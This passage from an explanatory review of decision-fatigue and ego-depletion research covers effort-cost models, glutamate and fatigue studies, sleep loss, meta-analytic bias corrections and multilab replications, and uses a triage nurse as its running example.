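Her ability is the same in every row, so the share of urgent calls she catches depends only on the ratio of the stakes to the price. If a right rating were worth 2 instead of 1, she would catch 93% of urgent calls at a price of 0.5. This sensitivity to the stakes is the main practical difference between this model and one in which a store runs empty.

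The price at which she stops looking also depends on how common urgent calls are. If only one case in fifty is bad, always answering "fine" is right 98% of the time, and a person stops looking at a price of about 0.26. At 0.25, that person catches about 10% of the bad cases, while the nurse caught 93% of urgent calls. The same tiredness may therefore stop people who check for rare problems from looking, while barely affecting someone whose cases are more mixed.

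These figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad, which is unrealistic for a medical advice line. If catching an urgent call is worth more than four times as much as correctly clearing a non-urgent one, a nurse who has stopped looking does better to rate every call urgent. Andersson and colleagues similarly expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, because a high rating takes fewer questions and is safer for both patient and nurse. When looking becomes harder, ratings can therefore go up or down, depending on how much each error matters to the nurse.

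### Experiments with rewards

Muraven and Slessareva compared depleted people who had more motivation with depleted people who had less, and their work is the usual evidence that tired people can do well when they have a reason to. Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2012) list other things that seem to help after a first act of self-control. In a study by Schmeichel and Vohs, thinking about personal values offset the loss, and in one by Denson and colleagues, people who believed they had taken caffeine responded less aggressively. Neither the thinking nor the false belief supplies any fuel, so these results are hard to reconcile with a store that only rest can refill. They are compatible with the revised version, in which people hold some energy back.

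But rewards usually make rested people try harder too. If a reward helps rested and tired people equally, the tired group's improvement is little evidence of what the first task did to them. An experiment therefore needs four groups, tired and rested, each with and without a reward, and preferably a measure of effort separate from performance.

In *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025) describe a preregistered experiment of this kind with 172 people. They measured effort by the change in systolic blood pressure (the pressure when the heart contracts) during the task. If exertion reduces motivation, tired people should make less effort than rested people when there is no reward, and a reward should close the gap. Another hypothesis is that tired people make extra effort to compensate for their tiredness if the reward justifies it. Both hypotheses predict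 that a reward will affect effort differently in tired and rested people.

Only the reward predicted effort, and all four groups performed about equally well. The first task does seem to have been demanding, since people who did the harder version reported feeling more depleted and had stronger blood pressure reactions. Mlynski and colleagues conclude that the results count against both ego depletion itself and the theories meant to explain it.

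The experiment supports the idea that people adjust their effort to what they stand to gain. It doesn't support the further claim that earlier work changes this adjustment, which is the claim decision fatigue depends on. The experiment could have missed a modest change, because with about 43 people per group, a difference between two groups has to reach roughly d = 0.43 to be significant. Trying harder may also not help much on this task, since the reward raised effort without improving performance. That would explain why all the groups did equally well, but not why tired and rested people made the same effort.

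### Beliefs about willpower

Job, Dweck and Walton reported in 2010 that ego depletion depends on what people believe about willpower. In their first study, with 60 participants, only people who thought willpower was limited did worse on a second self-control task. They also found that changing people's beliefs strengthened or weakened the effect. If this is right, part of what looks like exhaustion is an expectation of exhaustion. A nurse who thinks hard decisions wear her out would start saving effort sooner than a colleague who thinks they energize her.

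Bermúdez and Murray (2024), in *Believe in your self-control*, report that later studies linked the belief that willpower is unlimited to better study habits and longer learning on a difficult task. They also report several failures to replicate the original result, and some studies in which people who thought willpower was unlimited showed more depletion. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, repeated the first study with a preregistered plan and 187 people, about three times the original number, and did not find the same pattern. Willpower beliefs also made no difference in exploratory tests in *A multisite preregistered paradigmatic test of the ego depletion* (2021).

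The replication is better evidence than the original study, because it was larger and its researchers had fixed the analysis in advance. Supporting studies have analyzed their data quite differently, for example by adjusting for different background factors, which makes chance findings more likely. Bermúdez and Murray also point out that if ego depletion is not real, there is no effect for beliefs to change. At present these studies add little to the case that effort becomes more burdensome.

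### Whether anyone can measure the price

Researchers can't observe the cost of effort directly. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) describes how they infer it. Many use the N-back task, in which people see a stream of letters and indicate whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. As N increases, people rate the task as more effortful and prefer easier versions. They will give up money, and even accept physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels. This is good evidence that hard thinking has a cost, but ratings and choices also shift with the setting and the other options available, so they don't reveal a single stable cost.

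Different measures can even move in opposite directions. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people doing a memory task tended to rate it as less effortful but more uncomfortable as it went on, so whether k appears to fall or rise depends on which rating a researcher uses. Discomfort seems closer to k, because it predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task and effort ratings did not.

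If researchers infer how unpleasant people find effort only from the behavior they want to explain, the view can fit any result. They could explain worse ratings in the afternoon by saying that effort had become more unpleasant, and steady ratings by saying that the stakes were high enough to make people keep trying anyway. Andersson and colleagues avoided this problem by committing in advance to the prediction that decision fatigue would produce more default ratings and more urgent ones. They found neither, and counted this as evidence against decision fatigue.

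A theory with a definite formula is also easier to refute. Suppose a tired nurse catches 47% of urgent calls, which implies an effort cost of 0.5 in the two-rating example. If her employer then doubles the value of a right rating, she should catch 93%. A rise to only 60% would refute the model, unless its defenders changed the formula afterward. Under the model, her urgent and non-urgent ratings should also be right equally often, about 88% of the time before the value is doubled. To test this with real nurses, researchers would first have to find out how much each kind of error matters to them, which is difficult but possible.

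Opportunity cost is easier to test, because an experimenter can change the alternatives. In Otto and Daw's *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, people responded faster and made more errors when rewards were coming quickly, which made their time more valuable. This suggests that people put in less effort when it delays other gains. However, what happens to a tired nurse is closer to losing interest in a task than to rushing to reach the next reward.

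In *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in three experiments. Making an alternative task pay more did not change how effortful or boring people found the main task, or how well they did it. Making the alternative more enjoyable may have changed how they felt, but it did not change their speed or accuracy. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people may instead dislike making errors. On that explanation, the nurse would avoid ambiguous calls because she is likely to get them wrong, whatever else she could be doing.

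Otto and colleagues raise a more basic problem with opportunity cost. If the best alternative to an N-back task is daydreaming, the value of daydreaming is the same whether N is two or three, so the harder version shouldn't feel more effortful. A defender can reply that the harder version leaves less capacity free for daydreaming. This works only because the defender has chosen a suitable definition of the alternative, and Otto and colleagues suspect that the theory allows too much freedom in choosing one.

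All these theories have the most trouble explaining why effort should become more burdensome over a day. Andersson and colleagues simply assumed that tiredness makes information harder to take in. Kurzban and colleagues can say that the longer a person stays on one task, the more likely something else has become more worthwhile. But, as Baumeister and Vohs objected, a nurse's alternatives may not have changed since the morning.

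Otto and colleagues review three possible sources of effort costs, only one of which has much to do with time. Tasks may share mental machinery that can handle only one of them properly, so the cost of neglecting the others grows the longer one task occupies it. The cost may instead depend on how much new information changes a person's beliefs, but the twentieth chest-pain call need not change them more than the first. Or some patterns of brain activity may take more energy to reach and maintain, which would explain why hard tasks cost more than easy ones, but not why the same task costs more later in the day. Agrawal and colleagues explain the rise by a growing backlog of experience to replay, but this works best for people who are still learning. For an experienced nurse, the cost may rise because hours of thinking have changed something in her brain or the rest of her body. Her reluctance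 would then be a reaction to that change, and a reward could persuade her to keep working without reversing the change.

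## The view that tiredness is a bodily state that rest repairs

If hours of thinking change something in the nurse's brain, researchers should be able to find the change, see it grow during hard work and see it fade with rest. No study described here has done all three in the same people, but several have found candidates. The best known is glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another. Tiredness could come from too little glutamate inside neurons, which need a supply of it, or from too much outside them, which disrupts signals and can be toxic.

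### Six hours of letters

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters … economic decisions*, had 40 people do two computer tasks over six and a quarter hours, with a new letter appearing every 1.6 seconds. In one task, people sorted each letter by vowel or consonant, or by upper or lower case, depending on its color. In the other, the N-back task, they judged whether each letter matched the one shown N letters earlier. For the 24 people in the hard group, the sorting rule switched 12 times in every 24 letters, and N was three. For the 16 in the easy group, the rule switched once in every 24 letters, and N was one.

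After each block of letters, everyone made four choices between €50 and a smaller sum. To get the €50, they might have to wait up to a year, do another half hour of the switching task, pedal an exercise bike for half an hour, or risk getting nothing. The smaller sum involved little or no waiting, effort or risk. Wiehler and colleagues adjusted the smaller sums so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

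Over the day, the hard group became less willing to wait, think or pedal for the €50, while the easy group did not. The hard group was no less willing to gamble for it. Their pupils also widened less while they chose, which the researchers took as a sign of less effort. They didn't choose any faster, so they weren't just rushing.

Their work on the letters held up much better. Both groups stayed above 80% correct, and the hard group's accuracy did not fall measurably faster than the easy group's. Correct answers earned money, and Wiehler and colleagues suggest that people kept making the greater effort where the benefit was clear. This experiment builds on a 2016 one by Blain and colleagues, which had the same result.

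The hard group's preferences changed, but their judgment didn't necessarily get worse, because taking €30 today over €50 in three months isn't a mistake. For the nurse, the closest equivalent would be a growing reluctance to ask another question when she can't tell whether it will help. She might not notice the change, because both groups reported about the same increase in tiredness.

Other work suggests that fatigue instead makes preferences less stable. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) came to this conclusion in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, after comparing people who did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with people who watched relaxing videos. Wiehler and colleagues found no such loss of consistency. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in length and in what the comparison group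 did, but they leave it unclear whether a tired nurse's choices would shift in one direction or just become less consistent.

### What happened to the glutamate

Wiehler and colleagues scanned participants three times during the day using magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of chemicals in a block of tissue. They measured the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that people use to hold rules in mind and override habits. For comparison, they also measured the primary visual cortex, which both groups used to see the letters.

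By the last session, the hard group had more glutamate in the prefrontal region than the easy group, but the groups did not differ in the visual cortex. The published statistics imply a gap of roughly d = 0.75, though this estimate is imprecise because the groups had only 24 and 16 people. The researchers scaled glutamate against each of three other chemicals, and on one of these scales the gap in the last session was not statistically significant.

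The gap also arose in an unexpected way. Wiehler and colleagues had predicted that glutamate would rise in the hard group. Instead, it fell in the easy group and stayed about level in the hard one. They explain this with a simple rule, in which the brain clears a fixed share of the glutamate and mental work adds more:

new level = old level − c·old level + a·work

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the result. Suppose the level starts at 100, the brain clears 10% per session, hard work adds 10 and easy work adds 7. The hard group stays at 100, while the easy group falls to about 90 by the fifth session. If the level starts at 50 instead, it rises in both groups. The explanation therefore depends on people arriving with high glutamate, perhaps because the scanner and the instructions were new to them. The researchers inferred this starting level after seeing the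 results, and they had no scan from before the work began.

A second measurement fitted the prediction better. Glutamate and the related chemical glutamine, which this measurement could not separate, moved more freely in the hard group's prefrontal cortex as the day went on. Molecules usually move more freely outside cells than inside them, so Wiehler and colleagues suggest that glutamate was building up outside. Within the hard group, people with a larger increase in this movement tended to shift further toward options that required less effort or waiting (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation with glutamate concentration was weaker and not significant.

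Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, objects that the amounts of glutamate are impossible. He reads the difference between the groups as 10 to 11%, or about 1 millimole per liter of tissue. The space outside cells makes up only about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration there would be about 5 millimoles per liter, around a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. Möller also calculates that the scanner's reading would rise by only 0.15% even if every synapse released its glutamate at once.

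This is a strong objection to the claim that the scan detected toxic waste between cells, but it doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Möller offers other possibilities. Glutamate takes part in the cell's energy supply as well as in signaling, so the easy group's level may have fallen because the task became routine and their neurons needed less energy. He also considers it plausible that hard work exhausts some resource within the brain, which would again mean that mental work draws on a kind of store.

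Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that the brain may be regulating some other substance linked to glutamate. They also can't explain why the prefrontal cortex should accumulate glutamate when the visual cortex does not. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Wiehler said that researchers were still far from showing that hard mental work causes a toxic buildup. The experiment also didn't test recovery, since nobody scanned the participants after a night's sleep.

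No direct replication appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026, and related studies have mixed results. *Cognitive engagement induces area-specific fingerprints of dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin, glutamate and GABA* reports no sign that glutamate accumulated outside cells during 20 minutes of a task with changing rules, but 20 minutes is a small part of a working day. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, which used a more powerful scanner on a different frontal region, found that people with middling glutamate levels made the most mental effort, so more glutamate does not simply mean less willingness to think. However, that study compared different people and did not follow them as they tired.

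There is better evidence that the prefrontal cortex is involved in fatigue, whatever the chemical cause. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) used noninvasive stimulation to disrupt part of the region before people chose whether to do a memory task. The disruption made people less willing to take on mental effort in general, but it also made their willingness depend less on how much effort they had already made. If the region only supplied the ability to think, disrupting it should not have had the second effect. The region seems to help determine how much past effort reduces people's willingness to do more.

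### Fatigue that a short rest removes and fatigue that it leaves

The model that Müller and colleagues fitted to people squeezing a handle describes how tiredness builds up and recovers without specifying a chemical. It has a recoverable component, RF, and an "unrecoverable" one, UF. Both start at 0.5. After a trial of work with effort E,

new RF = old RF + α·E

new UF = old UF + θ·E

and after a rest of length T,

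new RF = old RF − δ·T

while UF stays the same. RF can't fall below its starting value. The parameters α, θ and δ differ from person to person. Fatigue then reduces the value of an offer of reward R:

value of working = R − (RF + UF)·k·E²

Here k is the person's dislike of effort when fresh, which the researchers estimated beforehand. Resting always has a value of 1, and a person usually picks the option with the higher value.

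Suppose that k = 0.15, α = 0.05, θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.3 (all invented values), and that the same offer, with R = 5 and E = 4, keeps coming up. Each trial of work adds 0.20 to RF and 0.04 to UF, and each rest has length 1.

| Trial | RF | UF | Value of working | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.60 | Work |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 2.02 | Work |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.45 | Work |
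| 4 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.87 | Rest |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.59 | Work |

One rest is enough to make the offer attractive again on the fifth trial. But UF keeps growing and reaches 1.18 after 17 trials of work. Even if the person then rests until RF is back to 0.5, working is worth only 0.97, so no number of short rests makes it worthwhile. Raising R from 5 to 6 makes it worthwhile again by increasing the value of working to 1.97. In this model, a large enough reward can always outweigh tiredness.

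The two components were associated with activity in separate parts of the frontal cortex. The slow component was associated with lower activity in the left middle frontal gyrus, where Wiehler and colleagues measured glutamate, and higher activity in the insula, which lies deeper in the brain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Feeling Mental Exhaustion?* (2025) describes another scanning study that linked the insula and the lateral prefrontal cortex to fatigue, this time from mental work.

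The name "unrecoverable" is misleading because the rests in the experiment lasted five seconds. The experiment shows that some fatigue outlasts a rest that short, but not whether lunch or a night's sleep would remove it. Müller and colleagues concede that boredom or the passage of time could explain part of the slow component.

Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023) extended the model to mental work in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*. Forty people chose between resting and doing arithmetic (adding or subtracting a rapid series of six numbers), and rated their fatigue after every trial. Their ratings rose with effort, fell with rest and predicted their next choices, much as in a matching experiment with handgrips. Errors also increased fatigue, but only in the arithmetic task. If the same is true of medical advice, a call that the nurse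 suspects she got wrong would tire her more than an equally long one that went well.

How long a rest needs to be is still uncertain. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* cites work in which patterns of brain activity took several minutes to return toward normal after a memory task, and longer after a harder version. The review proposes that charged particles in the fluid between cells may be responsible for the delay. This is still a hypothesis, but a recovery time of minutes would fit the fast component better than the slow one.

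### Parts of the brain that seem to fall asleep

A tired brain may also show some of the same activity as a sleeping brain. Scalp recordings show large, slow waves during deep sleep. Similar waves appear in awake people, particularly in brain areas they have been using for a long time. Animal studies have linked these waves to short periods in which groups of neurons stop firing. If this happens in an area a person needs for a task, their attention can lapse.

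Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, looked for sleep-like slow waves in the brain after about 45 minutes of self-control. One group suppressed their emotions, gave false answers and did the Stroop task, while a comparison group did versions of these tasks that needed no self-control. The researchers recorded brain activity in 44 people, and among them slow waves at the front of the head increased more in the self-control group.

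Everyone then played games for money. In one, called Hawk and Dove, each player chose between sharing peacefully and trying to seize the prize. In the comparison group, 86% chose to share, compared with 41% in the self-control group. In a second preregistered experiment, with 403 people, players were again more aggressive after exerting self-control. They were also more likely to punish others at random and less likely to punish people who had failed to contribute to a common fund.

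The replication makes the change in behavior fairly credible, but the change was narrow. The two groups did not differ in how much they gave away, what offers they made or accepted, or how much they contributed. They also did equally well on a test of holding back a response, though Ordali and colleagues suggest that practice may have hidden the effect of fatigue on that test. As with the €50 choices, an aggressive move is not necessarily a bad one, since seizing the prize pays off against an opponent who gives way.

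The researchers did not show that the slow waves caused the aggression. If such waves do impair thinking, they would matter a lot to the dispute over effort, because a nurse whose neurons briefly stop firing may miss the crucial word no matter how high the stakes are.

### Lost sleep and the time of day

Slow waves also increase across the brain when people go without sleep, and the evidence of impairment is much stronger for sleep loss. According to *Interactions between sleep habits and self-control*, it is well established that sleep deprivation reduces brain activity, particularly in the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

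*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined results from 70 articles. Sleep loss increased lapses in simple attention by nearly 0.8 standard deviations. Its effect on reasoning accuracy was about 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A nurse taking calls after a night without sleep is therefore more likely to miss a hesitation in a caller's voice than to draw the wrong conclusion from one she has noticed.

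Missing things can still lead to bad decisions, as a randomized trial in intensive care units showed. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, with one that had shorter shifts and fewer hours per week. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the other. Serious diagnostic errors, which are closest to failures of practical judgment, were more than five times as common under the traditional schedule, though there were few of them. The trial can't show how much of the harm came from lost sleep and how much from long working hours.

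Time of day affects performance separately from time awake. In *Circadian and sleep/wake dependent aspects of subjective alertness and cognitive performance*, Dijk, Duffy and Czeisler (1992) had people live on 28-hour days, so that they went to bed and got up at constantly changing points of their body clock. Performance got worse the longer people had been awake. It also rose and fell with the body clock, and was poor around the time when body temperature is lowest, which for most people is the early morning.

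These influences are easy to confuse with the effect of earlier decisions. Suppose the nurse gets up at noon and works from nine in the evening until five in the morning. By the end, she has taken 21 calls, but she has also been awake for 17 hours and is near the low point of her body clock. If her ratings are worse at five than at nine, the calls may not be the cause. A researcher would have to compare her with nurses who had been awake just as long at the same hour but had taken fewer calls.

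### Whether decisions have any special role

Explaining tiredness as a bodily state leads to nearly the same predictions about a nurse's shift as explaining it as the depletion of a store of judgment. If Möller is right to suggest that a resource is exhausted, the bodily state might even be a shortage of something. But many kinds of demanding thought would use that resource, so the nurse would deplete it by writing reports as well as by rating calls.

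The fatigue experiments give some reason to think that deciding is not what tires people. Before the main task, Müller and colleagues had people make 75 choices between working and resting, but carry out only a tenth of them. They kept accepting the better offers more than 95% of the time. In the main task, where they had to squeeze the handle every time they chose to work, they began to turn the same offers down. Seventy-five simple choices with breaks are a mild test, but Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, told people when to squeeze and when to rest instead of letting them choose. The same two-component model still described how tired people felt.

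The main evidence against this view is the computer experiment by Vohs and colleagues, in which students who chose the parts gave up sooner on anagrams than students who only thought about them. If that result held up in a large preregistered study, effort and waking hours would not fully explain tiredness, because committing to a choice would itself be tiring. Until then, a limit on the number of calls looks like a crude way to protect the nurse's callers, since it would treat twenty routine calls after a good night's sleep as more dangerous than five difficult ones after a night without sleep.

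## Whether mental effort impairs later performance in the laboratory

People should usually do worse on a demanding task if they have just finished another one, whether effort drains a store, makes further effort less appealing or changes the state of the brain. Psychologists have tested this hundreds of times with the two-task method. For more than a decade, most published experiments found the expected effect. Larger and more careful experiments then found little or no effect, until a 2025 study that made people work for much longer did find one.

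### Correcting for missing failures

In 2010, Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 experiments from 83 published studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62. The experiments had about 54 people each. Even if the true effect were 0.62, experiments that small would reach statistical significance only about 55% of the time, so about 89 of the 198 should have failed, but only 47 did. Researchers had probably left many failures unpublished or adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

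Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, tried to estimate what the average would have been without this filtering. Since small experiments can detect only large effects, selective publication inflates their results most. One common correction fits a line through the results:

observed effect = a + b·(standard error)

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move a result, and it shrinks as experiments get larger. The corrected estimate, *a*, is the effect expected from an infinitely large experiment. Suppose experiments with 50 people (standard error 0.28) find an average effect of 0.60, and experiments with 200 people (standard error 0.14) find 0.30. A line through these two points gives an effect of zero at a standard error of zero, so the corrected estimate is zero even though both averages are positive. Carter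 and McCullough found strong signs of publication bias in the 2010 data, and a corrected effect no different from zero.

This kind of correction can lower the estimated effect too much. A team that spends an hour tiring each participant will probably test fewer people, so some small experiments may find larger effects because they tire people more. Inzlicht, Gervais and Berkman (2015) argued in *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine the size of the ego depletion effect* that such statistics could not settle the question.

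The answer also depends on which experiments go into the average. *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect* (Carter, Kofler and colleagues, 2015) added many unpublished experiments and left out experiments with doubtful measures of self-control. The average effect was 0.43 before correction and either 0.24 or roughly zero afterward, depending on the correction method. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, a reliable effect remained only for scores on standardized tests. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, a defense of ego depletion, objected that Carter and colleagues had discarded most of the published work and relied heavily on unpublished studies from a small group of researchers. *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect* (Dang, 2017) selected experiments differently and found an average of 0.38 before correction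 and 0.24 after. *Is ego depletion real* (2018) judged the evidence inconclusive, despite several hundred published studies.

More small experiments would not have helped. In an earlier commentary, Carter and McCullough calculated that if the true effect is about 0.25, an experiment needs more than 460 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiments in the 2010 analysis had about an eighth as many.

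### Three projects with many laboratories

To get enough people, groups of laboratories agreed on a procedure in advance and pooled their results. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) reports results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. For seven and a half minutes, people watched words on a screen and pressed a button whenever one contained an *e*. In the harder version, they had to hold back if the *e* was next to a vowel or one letter away from one. Everyone then picked out a target number from a row of three while ignoring misleading cues. The effect of the harder version on this second task was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the laboratories had predicted an effect, so skeptics had not rigged the test.

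*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment that had recently found an effect of d = 0.48. Twelve laboratories tested 1,775 people on a Stroop task with 256 words. In the harder version, three-quarters of the words named a different color from the one they appeared in. People then did an antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears on the other side for a tenth of a second. Anyone who glances at the flash is likely to miss the letter. Those who had done the harder version made slightly more errors, about 40% compared with 38%. The effect was d = 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19, so it was probably real but about a fifth of the size of the original effect.

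Kathleen Vohs, who had led the 2008 experiments on choice, also led the largest project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The project's leaders asked specialists in ego depletion to suggest tasks, and did not see the data until other analysts had run the main tests. Thirty-six laboratories each used one of two procedures, testing 3,531 people in total.

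In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every *e* on a printed page for seven minutes. They then spent up to eight minutes on a second page, where half of them had to follow a more complicated rule. Afterward, they traced figures for as long as they were willing, up to 20 minutes, without knowing that two of the three figures were impossible to complete. In the other 16 laboratories, people spent five minutes writing about a trip, and half of them could not use the letters A and N. They then estimated quantities, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

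The overall effect was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around 0.30. If those two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance of no effect is about 81%. That comparison doesn't rule out an effect as small as 0.06. People who had followed the complicated rule gave up on the figures about 27 seconds earlier, out of roughly 17 minutes. The writing task made almost no difference to people's estimates (d = 0.01).

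Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of the participants from these results under rules fixed in advance, for reasons such as making too many errors on the first task or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, though the Bayes factor favored neither an effect nor its absence. Baumeister complains that a journal editor made researchers on an unnamed project feature a failed analysis and bury a successful one. If he means this project, the complaint is weak, because the failed analysis was the one the team had preregistered, the published summary reports both, and 0.06 and 0.08 hardly differ.

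### Whether the first tasks tired people

Baumeister's main defense is that short computer tasks do not tire people, so an experiment that uses one does not test the theory. He compares such a task to waking up ten minutes early, which has less effect than losing four hours of sleep. He says the organizers of the 2016 project rejected the procedures he suggested because they wanted a quick computerized task. According to Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, the organizers said they had chosen their tasks on his recommendation. Baumeister replies that he only passed on a colleague's suggestion and knew nothing about the procedure.

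The replication's task seems to have been a poor choice. Dang (2016), in a commentary with the same title as the replication, reanalyzed the data from 2,058 participants and found that those who did the harder version felt hardly more tired than the others. The organizers had also dropped a step from the original procedure, in which people first cross out every *e* to form a habit they later have to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, answered that people still had to suppress an urge to respond to every *e*, and that the task was about as long as many that had produced the effect before.

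The defense is less convincing for the two projects from 2021, in which the harder tasks did make people somewhat more tired.

| Project | Year | First task | Extra tiredness (d) | Worse on second task (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis | 2016 | Spotting letters for 7.5 minutes | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues | 2021 | Naming the colors of 256 words | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 2021 | Crossing out letters for up to 15 minutes, or writing for 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

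In the project led by Vohs, people given harder first tasks also found them far more effortful (d = 1.64) and frustrating (d = 1.14) than the other group found theirs. But their average tiredness was only 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.9 in the other group. Baumeister is right that these experiments reveal little about people who are worn out.

But the theory did not originally require people to be worn out. In its best-known experiment, students gave up on puzzles after a short time beside a plate of cookies. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019) notes that the large majority of ego-depletion experiments used first tasks of less than ten minutes. If tasks that short are too weak to deplete anyone, positive results from them cannot support the theory either. Yet Baumeister counts hundreds of these results as successful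 replications.

He also argues that luck cannot explain so many positive results, because it would have produced just as many in the opposite direction. Selective publication is a good explanation for the imbalance, since researchers looking for depletion had little reason to publish opposite results. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* reports four studies that used the field's most common procedures. None found a significant effect, and most of the differences were in the opposite direction. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also failed to find depletion in data from another project with many laboratories. Publication bias may now work against positive findings, as Baumeister says reviewers reject them because they assume the effect isn't real.

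The two procedures in the 2021 project also raise a problem for the idea that effort drains a common store. People found writing without the letters A and N far more effortful than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), but found the complicated crossing-out rule only moderately harder than the simple one (d = 0.46). If more effort drains more of the store, the writing task should have impaired later performance more. Instead, the effect on later performance was 0.01 after writing and 0.12 after crossing out letters, although chance could explain this difference.

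The second tasks differed, however, and one may have been a bad measure of self-control. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, doubt that guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon takes self-control. The test awards points for answers close to those of an earlier sample of people, whatever the true number is, and its designers meant it mainly to help identify conditions such as dementia. Englert and Bertrams also suggest that the comparison group needed self-control too, because crossing out every *e* for 15 minutes is so boring. These objections weaken the evidence against ego depletion but are not evidence for it.

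### People who said they were tired

Supporters of the theory can also point to the participants who reported the most tiredness or effort. In the project led by Vohs, the harder first task seemed to impair later performance more among people who reported more fatigue. In the 2016 data, Dang found that people who reported putting more effort into the harder version responded more slowly afterward, but found no such pattern for the easier version. Baumeister takes this to mean that the 2016 experiment depleted people only slightly, but had the predicted effect to the extent that it did.

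This evidence is weak because researchers can randomly assign people to a hard task, but they cannot assign them to feel tired. The comparison can therefore mislead, as in an invented example where the first task has no effect on the second. In each group of 100 people, 30 slept badly and score 40 on the second task, while the other 70 score 60. The hard task feels tiring only to the 30 bad sleepers. The easy task is dull, and 30 people with nothing else in common call it tiring.

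| | Average score after hard task | Average score after easy task | Apparent effect of hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said they were tired | 40 | 54 | 14 points worse |
| People who said they were not | 60 | 54 | 6 points better |
| Everyone | 54 | 54 | None |

Anyone who looked only at the tired people would seem to find strong ego depletion, even though the hard task had not impaired anyone's performance, because the people it tired would have done badly anyway.

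The timing of the questions adds to the doubt. In the project led by Vohs, people rated how tired the first task had made them only after finishing the second. Someone who had just given up on the figures might well have concluded that the first task had been exhausting.

The two sets of data also differ in what went with a larger effect. In 2016 it was reported effort but not reported tiredness, and in 2021 it was the reverse. Dang's result was statistically strong, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who respond slowly may simply find complicated rules more of an effort. To find out whether tiredness impairs performance, researchers have to choose people at random and make them much more tired than the others.

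### Making people work for longer

Radel and colleagues tried this with an hour-long Stroop task. They pointed out that people doing a single task of this kind continuously rarely get worse at it in the first 40 minutes, so it would be surprising if 10 minutes impaired their performance on a later task. Before and after the hour, participants did a Simon task, in which they pressed a left or right key according to the color of a circle. People are slower when the circle appears on the opposite side from the correct key, and the size of this delay shows how hard they find it to override the urge to press the key on the circle's side.

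In the first of two studies, with 82 people, the delay grew from 17 to 25 thousandths of a second after the harder Stroop task but did not change significantly after an easy version. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.9% in the harder-task group and stayed at about 95% in the other. But the harder-task group had started with the shorter delay, so part of the increase may have been a return to normal. In the second study, 52 people did both versions, and the effect did not appear. Radel and colleagues could not explain why the two studies' results differed, and concluded that it was hard to be sure of the effect even under conditions designed to produce it.

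*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested long tasks on a much larger scale. It recruited 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online, for a demanding antisaccade task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes, followed by a Go-Nogo task, which requires people to respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. The effect was d = 0.31 to 0.35 and did not vary measurably between samples. The data were more than 700 times more likely if the effect was real than if it was not. Someone who had put the odds at 100 to 1 against the effect should now put them at at least 7 to 1 in favor.

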